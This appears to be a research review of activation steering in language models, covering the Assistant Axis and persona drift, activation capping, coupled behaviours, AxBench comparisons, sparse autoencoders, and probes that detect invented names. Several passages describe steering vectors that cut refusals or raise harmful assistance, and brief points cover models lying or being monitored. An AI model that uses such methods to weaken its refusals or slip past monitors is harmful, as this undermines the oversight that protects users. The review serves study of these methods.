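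The model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, although the word "drift" suggests a gradual loss of character. In a regression, the content of the user's message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variance in how far it had moved since the previous reply. In one conversation, Qwen began in the role of an insider trader's information broker and returned to the assistant's range after several ordinary requests for explanations. It then refused a harmful request in half of the repeated runs, after complying with earlier harmful requests every time. Low projections may also partly reflect the style that a topic calls for, since replies about grief and code differ whoever is speaking.

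To test whether distance from the assistant predicts harmful answers, the researchers created 2,750 opening exchanges in different roles and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The model's position on the axis in the first exchange correlated with its rate of harmful answers in the second at 0.39 to 0.52, accounting for about 15% to 27% of the variation. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis measures departure from the default character, but the rate of harmful answers also depends on which character replaces it.

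The stability of coding conversations may not extend to long sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that when models work as coding agents over many steps, their outputs shift away from the helpful-assistant style. It measured the text and not the activations, so it doesn't show whether the models also moved along the axis.

### Limiting activations along the axis

To limit drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which changes only activations whose projection is below a minimum:

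h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum. If τ is 3 and the projection is 1, the formula adds 2v and raises the projection to 3. If the projection is 5, nothing changes. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their collection of responses. They capped activations in layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

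Capping reduced harmful responses to the role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers used these same evaluations to choose the layers and the minimum, so the trade-off may be somewhat worse on new data. They also replayed the user messages from a few troubling conversations. In one, Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it identified the signs of serious distress and encouraged the user to seek out other people.

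A shift along the axis can accompany a change in behaviour without causing it. *Social Priors* (2026) studied four versions of Qwen3-32B that had learned descriptions of AI users, and all four had shifted away from the assistant end of the axis. Capping their activations along the axis with the published settings left their endorsement of what they had learned at 0.97 or higher, so the new beliefs didn't depend on the shift, although training had produced both.

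The minimum also depends on the language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) computed the axis for Qwen3-32B separately in 31 languages. Cosine similarities with the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. Sampling error explains little of this difference, since two independent runs had a cosine of 0.97 in English and 0.89 in Swahili, and correcting for that noise raises the Swahili figure only to about 0.41. The prompts were unchecked machine translations, which could explain some of the rest. In all 30 other languages, the default assistant lay below the English minimum, so English settings would alter the model's ordinary answers in those languages. The choice of axis made little difference for steering. When the model was steered away from the assistant in nine languages, using each language's own axis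 gave a rate of harmful assistance only 2.1 percentage points higher than using the English axis.

Subtracting the average role also removes whatever the roles and the assistant share. *Many Are My Names* (2026) studied this overlap with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained without labels to break activations into many directions, few of them active at once. Features associated with the assistant's traits and identity stayed active when a model played a role in conversation, but not when it wrote a story about a character. The Assistant Axis therefore omits such features if they are equally active in the assistant and the roles, while using story characters as the baseline would keep them.

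### When steering one behaviour brings out another

Directions for different traits often overlap. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a similarity of 0.60, and steering a model to be more nervous also made it more careless, though by only 18% as much. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing the overlap between vectors would eliminate such side effects, using behaviours that they had deliberately linked.

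Researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about invented characters, each with two unrelated behaviours. For example, one character loves owls and acacia trees, and another explains science in the style of a rubber duck and discourages human friendships. After this training, the model showed neither behaviour spontaneously. But when the researchers trained it further on only one of a character's behaviours, the other appeared too. They call this link a behavioural coupling.

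For steering, the researchers skipped the further training and computed a difference-in-means vector for one behaviour of each pair. Five system prompts elicited the behaviour, and five elicited a refusal or a contrasting behaviour, such as a preference for eagles instead of owls. The contrast with eagles is a good baseline because it cancels the general effect of having a favourite animal. The researchers sampled 500 responses for each set of prompts, discarded those that didn't follow their prompt, averaged activations over the response tokens and took the difference between the two averages. They added this vector to the activations of the model trained on the documents, at various layers and strengths.

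At its best settings, every vector produced its own behaviour in 100% of responses. To remove the overlap between two behaviours, the researchers computed a vector for the second behaviour in the same way and projected it out of the first. The table shows the highest rate at which the second behaviour appeared before and after this step.

| Behaviour steered | Other behaviour | Original vector | Overlap removed |
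|---|---|---|---|
| Love of owls | Love of acacia trees | 60% | 70% |
| Interest in quantum mechanics | Wish to conquer humanity | 90% | 80% |
| Rubber-duck style | Discouraging friendships | 70% | 60% |

The original vectors did not bring out the second behaviour in a model that had not been trained on the documents, so the effect depends on what the model had learned. Removing the overlap hardly changed the rates. The changes of 10 points probably correspond to one answer each, since there were ten test questions and the model always chose its most likely next token. Each figure is also the best result from many settings, which makes small differences even less informative.

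Hahm and colleagues conclude that overlap between the vectors can't fully explain the coupling. This is reasonable, because steering with one vector can also produce the other's effects even when the two are perpendicular at that layer (a cosine of 0). Suppose a later layer has learned to activate "acacia" whenever "owl" is active. Adding an owl vector with no acacia component will then activate both. The generated text could also link the two, if the model first writes something typical of the character and then continues consistently with what it wrote.

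### Combining directions

Users may want several changes at once, such as short answers in German. In September 2026, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, tested whether adding a vector for each change would produce them together. They computed difference-in-means vectors for output language, conciseness and a lower tendency to refuse, using activations at the last token of the prompt. They scaled each vector to length 1, then multiplied it by a chosen strength. They added each one at a layer where it worked well alone, which was early for language and near the middle for the other two. They used two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

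The score for a combination was the harmonic mean of its success on each attribute and the relevance of the answers, so a low value on any one of them lowered the score sharply. Language combined with fewer refusals scored higher on average than a prompt asking for both, in all four models. Language combined with conciseness generally scored lower than prompting. Even successful answers could lack detail. Asked how vaccines work and what herd immunity is, one model replied in German that vaccines protect against infection and that no infection means no illness and no pain, without mentioning herd immunity.

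Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors combine well when they are nearly perpendicular. The cosines between their vectors were all near 0, except that the language and conciseness vectors were slightly similar in late layers. But the researchers added these two in earlier layers, where they weren't similar, so the similarity probably didn't cause the pair to do worse than prompting. A simpler explanation is that prompting works better for some traits than for others. Models readily follow a request to be brief, but they often kept refusing when the prompt told them not to. Adding all three vectors beat prompting in every model, even though the three include the weaker pair, which fits this explanation better than the geometric one.

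Zeng and colleagues tried all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, adding both vectors at the same layer. Two traits that the model normally shows only weakly could suppress each other, leaving both well below the level each reached alone. This never happened when the pair included a trait the model already showed strongly. Such a trait doesn't depend on the added vector, which may be why it survives. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes another way to combine vectors, in which one vector's component along the other is removed before both are added. Given the results for coupled behaviours, this can't ensure that the traits stay separate.

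### The part that all fine-tuned models share

Researchers can also look for a trait's direction by training a model to show the trait and measuring how its activations change. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) notes that earlier work found that directions for different traits tend to shift together during such fine-tuning. In October 2026, Hunter, Terry and colleagues measured how much of the change is common to all traits in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*.

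The researchers fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each on examples of a different trait, and gave every copy the same 50 neutral prompts. Each trait's direction was its copy's average activation at layer 31 minus the original model's. All 276 pairs of directions had positive cosine similarities, between 0.09 and 0.84. A component common to all the directions made up about 52% of each one's length. After removing it, they compared the directions of traits that had tended to change in opposite ways in the models' behaviour, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources. These directions were no more opposed than those of random pairs of traits (p = 0.68).

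A large enough shared component can make opposite traits look similar, but a component of this size can't do so if the traits are exact opposites. For example, if the first coordinate is the shared change and the second is the change specific to a trait, two exactly opposite traits could have the directions (3, 5) and (3, −5). The shared part is 51% of each direction's length, and the cosine is still −0.47. With a larger shared part, as in (10, 5) and (10, −5), the cosine would be 0.6. No pair in the experiment had a negative cosine, so even without removing the shared component, we can tell that no two traits were exact opposites apart from it.

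This result doesn't rule out that a single trait has opposite poles in activation space. Caring about humans and acquiring resources are different traits, and training a model on either can change many other things about it. Testing for opposite poles would mean training one copy of a model to care about people and another to be indifferent to them. The experiment also covers only small models and activations on neutral prompts, where a trait may barely show.

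The original model is a poor baseline for these directions because it has had no fine-tuning, as well as lacking the trait. The difference between it and a fine-tuned copy therefore includes c, the contribution of fine-tuning in general, as well as that of the trait. In later experiments, Hunter and colleagues found that traits in Qwen3.5-9B, which had already had assistant training, tended to move back towards those of its base version, whatever the fine-tuning was for. That can't explain c in the 24 copies, because they started from a base model with no assistant training to lose. They may instead have learned a common format or style from their examples.

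A model fine-tuned on neutral examples of the same length and format would be a better baseline. The researchers trained such models in their later experiments, but only to compare behaviour. Across traits, the changes after neutral training correlated at only 0.46 with the average changes after training on other traits, so a neutral baseline would probably remove only part of c. Subtracting the average of the other trained copies would remove more, but that average depends on which traits were chosen. If most of those traits make the model more emotional, subtracting the average also removes some of the emotion from a direction such as the one for neuroticism.

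Work on the Assistant Axis, by contrast, studies the shared component. The direction from the default assistant to a pirate combines what is specific to pirates with the departure from the assistant that all roles share. Averaging these directions over all roles leaves mainly the shared departure, which is the Assistant Axis with its sign reversed. One would therefore subtract the average of the other roles to make a model talk like a pirate while remaining a helpful assistant, but use the default assistant as the baseline to measure how far the model has moved from its usual character.

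## Evidence from comparing methods of detection and control

Steering a model with a direction may work better than no intervention but worse than prompting or fine-tuning it. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested more than a dozen methods of detection and steering on the same 500 concepts.

### The AxBench comparison

Each concept in the benchmark is a short description, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or code that contains syntax errors. A language model wrote these descriptions to label features of sparse autoencoders. Wu and colleagues used the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and took activations from two layers of each. They collected 144 training examples per concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive half, which had to include the concept, and the negative half were the Gemma model's ordinary replies.

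The detection test used about 72 new texts per concept. These included hard negatives, which contain a word related to the concept but use it in another sense. In the steering test, the model answered ten general instructions per concept at 14 steering strengths. Five instructions served to choose the strength and the other five to measure the result. A judge model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), for relevance to the instruction (r) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean

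S = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

and is 0 if any of the three is 0. A fluent, relevant reply with only a weak trace of the concept scores 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5, while one that omits the concept scores 0. The table shows averages over both models and all layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained changes to activations) | – | 0.741 |
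| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (small trained additions to the weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The difference in means had the highest average detection score, though its lead over the linear probe and ReFT-r1 was not statistically significant. It steered better than the probe and the sparse autoencoders, but its average steering score of 0.239 was only about a quarter of prompting's. The smallest possible score above 0 is 1, so at most 24% of its replies scored any points. The rest lacked the concept, ignored the instruction, or were not fluent. With prompting, between 45% and 89% of replies scored points.

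Prompting's score also rose with model size, from about 0.7 in the smaller model to 1.07 in the larger one, while the difference in means scored between 0.16 and 0.32 in both. The benchmark may underestimate prompting because it cuts replies off after 128 tokens. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) tests newer Gemma models with longer replies for this reason.

A classifier that only counts words reached an AUROC of 0.914, so most of the texts are easy to classify, which makes the high detection scores less impressive. The lead over prompting may also be partly an artifact. Wu and colleagues scored prompting by asking a judge model to rate each text 0, 1 or 2, and such a coarse scale produces many ties, which tend to lower the AUROC.

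The training data may also have made the difference in means a less effective steering vector. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so the vector includes any difference in style between the two models. All 500 concepts share the same negative examples, so this style component should be similar in all 500 vectors. Using positive examples of other concepts as the baseline would cancel most of it, because GPT-4o-mini wrote those too.

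*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises the concepts as often too fine-grained and not organised by subject or level. Most of them are topics or features of text, and models readily include a topic when asked, so the ranking may not hold for behaviour that a model resists, such as admitting to a lie.

### The case for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder supplies thousands of directions, called features, and its user has to pick one. When Wu and colleagues picked the feature that best classified the training examples, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that most features in the Gemma-2 models either respond to a concept in the text or make the model write about it, but not both, which may explain the result. Selecting features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the AxBench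 score in the larger model. Features selected this way steered better than any other activation-based method at layer 31 and reached 90.7% of the best such method's score at layer 20.

A second reply, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), followed in May 2026. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels that a language model had written with tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They looked for features active mainly in posts with a particular tag, discarded features that had little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag from each of 11 forums. They used the larger Gemma-2 model, at layers 17 and 32, and sparser autoencoders than Wu and colleagues had used.

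On several forums, steering with these features scored roughly 0.6, about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark. Jørgensen and Hansen present choosing the strength separately for each feature as another improvement, but Wu and colleagues report having already done this for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen did use more replies to make this choice, 15 per strength instead of 5.

Their results show that Wu and colleagues underestimated what some features can do, but don't overturn the ranking. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels and stayed ahead, so the new concepts are probably easier. LoRA and the difference in means might also have scored higher on the new concepts, but their scores come from the old ones. The claim in the paper's title that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines therefore rests on comparing scores from different tasks.

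Keeping only the 50 best pairs shows that some features steer well towards some topics, but not whether a good feature exists for a given topic, which a user who starts with a topic needs to know. The difference in means doesn't have this problem, because a user can compute it from any set of examples.

### Why a good detector can be a poor control

Detection requires that the two classes lie far apart relative to their spread, whereas steering requires that later layers turn the added vector into the desired output. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation records that the text has mentioned a bridge, and the second makes the model mention one next. If the class averages differ by δ = (10, 1) and each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, projection on δ separates the classes almost perfectly. But a step of length 1 along δ raises the second coordinate by only about 0.1. Raising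 it by 1 also changes the first by 10, which may disturb the rest of the computation. This would fit the AxBench result that replies became less relevant as steering strength increased, whatever the method.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested the second requirement on 24 sets of paired concepts. It measured how closely each concept's representation in the intermediate layers aligned with the matrix that turns the final activation into token scores. The rank correlation between this alignment and the largest effect of steering was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Some concepts were present in the activations but not aligned with the output, and steering towards them had no effect. Both measures concern the scores of output tokens, which makes the correlation less surprising. A well-aligned vector may also just promote certain words, like the possible "Yes" direction in the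 work of Yu and colleagues.

Linear probes have the additional problem that their weights tilt away from the difference in means to correct for other features. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much of this tilt is useful for each purpose. They computed a series of directions

(Σ + λI)⁻¹ δ

where I is the identity matrix and a larger λ brings the direction closer to δ. In the earlier example with δ = (0, 2), setting λ to the average variance, 2.5, reduces the tilt from 31 to 17 degrees.

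They tested these directions for truthfulness and for positive sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They set the steering strength for each direction so that it changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. This avoids the unequal vector lengths that complicate the comparison by Marks and Tegmark. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to δ than the best probe was. Across ten layers, this held in 59 of 60 cases.

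For sentiment, a direction between the two extremes steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference in means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched.

Training can find better steering directions than averaging. ReFT-r1 also adds a single vector and used the same 144 examples, but it scored more than twice as high on AxBench as the difference in means. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a trained shift of the activations steered the smaller Gemma-2 model nearly as well as LoRA on the same 500 concepts. Adding vectors can therefore work well, even though the difference in means did poorly.

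### Detecting invented names without preventing fabrication

A small model asked for the capital of Norlandia, a country that doesn't exist, often makes one up. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues investigated whether a direction that detects invented names can prevent this in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, a preprint from June 2026. They gave Gemma 2 2B a set of 50 questions about invented things and 50 about real ones, and recorded its activations at the last token of each prompt. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. The difference between the groups' mean activations also separated them perfectly, but when the researchers added this difference to the activations while the model answered, the model refused less often and fabricated more.

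The arithmetic of averages can explain this. For any direction u of length 1, the dot product δ · u equals the difference between the two groups' average projections on u. Galeone and colleagues report that activations for invented names lay 24.9 lower along their refusal direction than activations for real names. Adding δ would therefore move an activation away from refusal, however well δ separates the groups. Galeone and colleagues also report a cosine of −0.06 between δ and the refusal direction, and treat it as essentially what chance would produce. In 2,304 dimensions, however, unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, and the negative sign fits the observed effect.

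The result is consistent with the steering experiment by Ardoin and colleagues, who made Llama 3 8B fabricate less by moving its activations towards those for real names. In both studies, the model fabricates more when its activations are closer to those for invented names. Galeone and colleagues call their result failed control because they expected a model that detects an unfamiliar name to decline to answer. But their vector does affect fabrication, and an obvious next test is to subtract it.

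They built their refusal direction by hand, subtracting the output vectors of words that begin an answer, such as "Yes", from those of words that often begin a refusal, such as "No". They made a second detection direction the same way, from cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and confident ones such as "Paris". Their central result is the angle between these two directions, which had a cosine between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models and was almost the same in Gemma before and after instruction tuning (0.1197 and 0.1200). They interpret this as a stable separation between knowing and acting.

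The word lists may explain much of this stability. "I" is on the positive list for both directions and "The" is on the negative list for both, while "It" is positive for one and negative for the other. If the output vectors of different words were perpendicular and equally long, these three overlaps alone would give a cosine of 0.11. The similar values across models may therefore be weak evidence of how the models represent knowledge.

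Steering with the hand-built detection direction, rotated 15 degrees towards refusal, raised refusals from 40% to 73% for 30 obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for 30 plausible ones, with one false alarm among 55 real questions. These increases are relative to no steering, so they don't show that the rotation helped. In a preliminary test with 20 invented names, the rotated direction produced only one more refusal than the unrotated one.

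The study is also small. The models had 1 to 9 billion parameters, and most experiments used 20 to 55 questions per condition. All five authors work for the same company, Alomana, so replication by another group would be valuable.

### Recognising unanswerable questions without abstaining

A July 2026 study found a similar gap in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 2,338 answerable questions and 1,031 unanswerable ones, such as predictions and hypothetical questions. A linear probe at layer 15 distinguished the two kinds with 97.4% balanced accuracy, but the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions. Probes that predicted whether the model would abstain correctly reached at most 74.1%.

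The study also projected the activations on the difference in means between answerable and unanswerable questions. On average, the unanswerable questions that the model answered lay slightly further towards the unanswerable end (−1.82) than those on which it abstained (−1.47). This difference is only about a third of the standard deviation within each group. More importantly, the model abstained on 27% of the answerable questions, as calculated from the study's counts, which is slightly more often than on the unanswerable ones. Either its abstentions had little to do with answerability or the labels were unreliable. A language model with only 3 billion parameters assigned the labels, and the author checked 15 by hand.

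The study did not steer the model, so it shows only that a probe could read answerability from the activations and that the model's abstentions did not match it. Many of the unanswerable questions ask for an opinion or a guess, so answering them is not necessarily a mistake. The probe may also have detected a type of question instead of a gap in the model's knowledge.

Sadeghi and Becker tested steering on three models. They asked each model 4,000 factual questions, sampled several answers to each, and labelled a question "unknown" if none of the answers was correct. Steering along the difference in means towards "unknown" increased abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on wrong answers that the model rarely repeated, but only by 2 to 5 points on wrong answers that it gave nearly every time. Steering rarely corrected a wrong answer, even when one of the other samples had been right.

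This direction worked as intended, unlike that of Galeone and colleagues, perhaps because its labels were based on whether the model answered correctly, not on whether a thing exists. The difference between uncertain and confident errors is weaker evidence about what the direction represents, because any general push towards declining would first change the answers the model was already uncertain about.

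### Prompting as a kind of steering

Prompts, like added vectors, work by changing a model's activations, so researchers can compare their effects directly. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, computed activations for the same reply with and without a steering prompt and took the difference at each token. For a prompt that made Llama-3.2-3B sycophantic, the difference was large at some tokens and nearly zero at others, whereas the usual steering methods add the same vector at every token.

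Heyman and Vandeputte then trained a vector whose strength at each token is set by max(0, w · h + b), where h is the activation at that token and the weights w and constant b are trained. They used replies in which prompting had produced the desired behaviour as training data. The method outperformed other kinds of activation steering on three benchmarks, and they report that it compares favourably with prompting on AxBench. Applying the difference in means with equal strength at every token may therefore be one reason it did so poorly on AxBench.

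In October 2026, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, worked out when changing an existing token can replace an added prompt token. Attention heads combine information from earlier tokens as a weighted average

o = Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ

where aⱼ is the weight on token j and vⱼ is what that token contributes. Suppose that two tokens have weights 1 and 1 and contributions 0 and 2, and that a prompt adds a third token with weight 2 and contribution 6. The output is then (0 + 2 + 12) / 4 = 3.5. Without the prompt, one can get the same output by giving the second token a weight of 3 and a contribution of 14/3. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, a single vector added to the token's activation can make both changes at once.

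The proof covers one attention head and holds all other activations fixed. The vector also depends on the prompt and on the token attending to it, so the match is no longer exact if a later token gives the prompt a different weight. In OLMo 3 7B, longer prompts were harder to match. The difference in means had a positive cosine with vectors that Zhu and Zhu fitted to match a safety prompt, so the two are related but not interchangeable.

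Steering usually continues throughout the reply, whereas a prompt comes before it. Zhu and Zhu therefore added difference-in-means vectors only at the last prompt token, or at that token and the next four. They tested four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on safety, positive sentiment, politeness and two ways of formatting the answer to a mathematics problem. Short steering often kept most of the effect of continuous steering and reduced accuracy less on exam or mathematics questions. It even changed the format of a final answer that came after a long stretch of reasoning.

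Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer in a box. Steering was more effective than prompting at preventing harmful replies and at getting the model to write the final answer as plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models tend to box mathematical answers anyway, so only the plain format goes against their default. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that models often kept refusing when a prompt told them not to, while vectors reduced refusals. AxBench has few tasks where the instruction conflicts with the model's default behaviour, which may be why its results favour prompting so strongly.

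### What directions offer when prompting steers better

The examples needed to compute a direction cost little. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 for each one that GPT-4o-mini generated, so 144 would cost under a cent. Once the direction exists, scoring a token takes one dot product with an activation that the model computes anyway. In the smaller Gemma-2 model, that is 2,304 multiplications, while asking a model about the text requires another run through billions of parameters. Steering, however, requires a search for a suitable strength, which prompting does not. Testing ten instructions at 14 strengths takes 140 replies per concept and layer.

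Scores that take little compute are most useful for monitoring large amounts of text, where the concept of interest is usually rare. Suppose that 1% of texts contain the concept and that scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes. With an AUROC of 0.942, a threshold that flags 1% of texts without the concept would catch about 46% of texts with it, and only about a third of all flagged texts would contain the concept. A direction could select texts for closer inspection by a person or a stronger model, but it would be too unreliable for the final classification.

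Researchers can also compare a direction with other directions or list the tokens it promotes, which they can't do with a fine-tuned model. Galeone and colleagues found that the top tokens for their difference in means were a mixture of unrelated ones, which suggested that the vector had captured the structure of the prompts. Researchers can use this check to spot such problems before any steering experiment, although a sensible list of tokens doesn't guarantee that the direction captures only the intended property.

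A score that doesn't rely on the model's own report is particularly useful when the model may be lying. But Yang and colleagues found that lying can reverse a truth direction, so the direction needs testing on known lies first. A linear probe doesn't rely on the model's report either, and in AxBench it detected concepts as well as the difference in means did. The difference in means is better when one wants a single vector for both detection and steering.

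Detection and control can also use different directions. Sadeghi and Becker steered towards "unknown" only on questions that a probe had flagged, to leave correct answers alone. This protected them, but Qwen was the only model where it also kept enough of the added abstention to meet the criteria set in advance.
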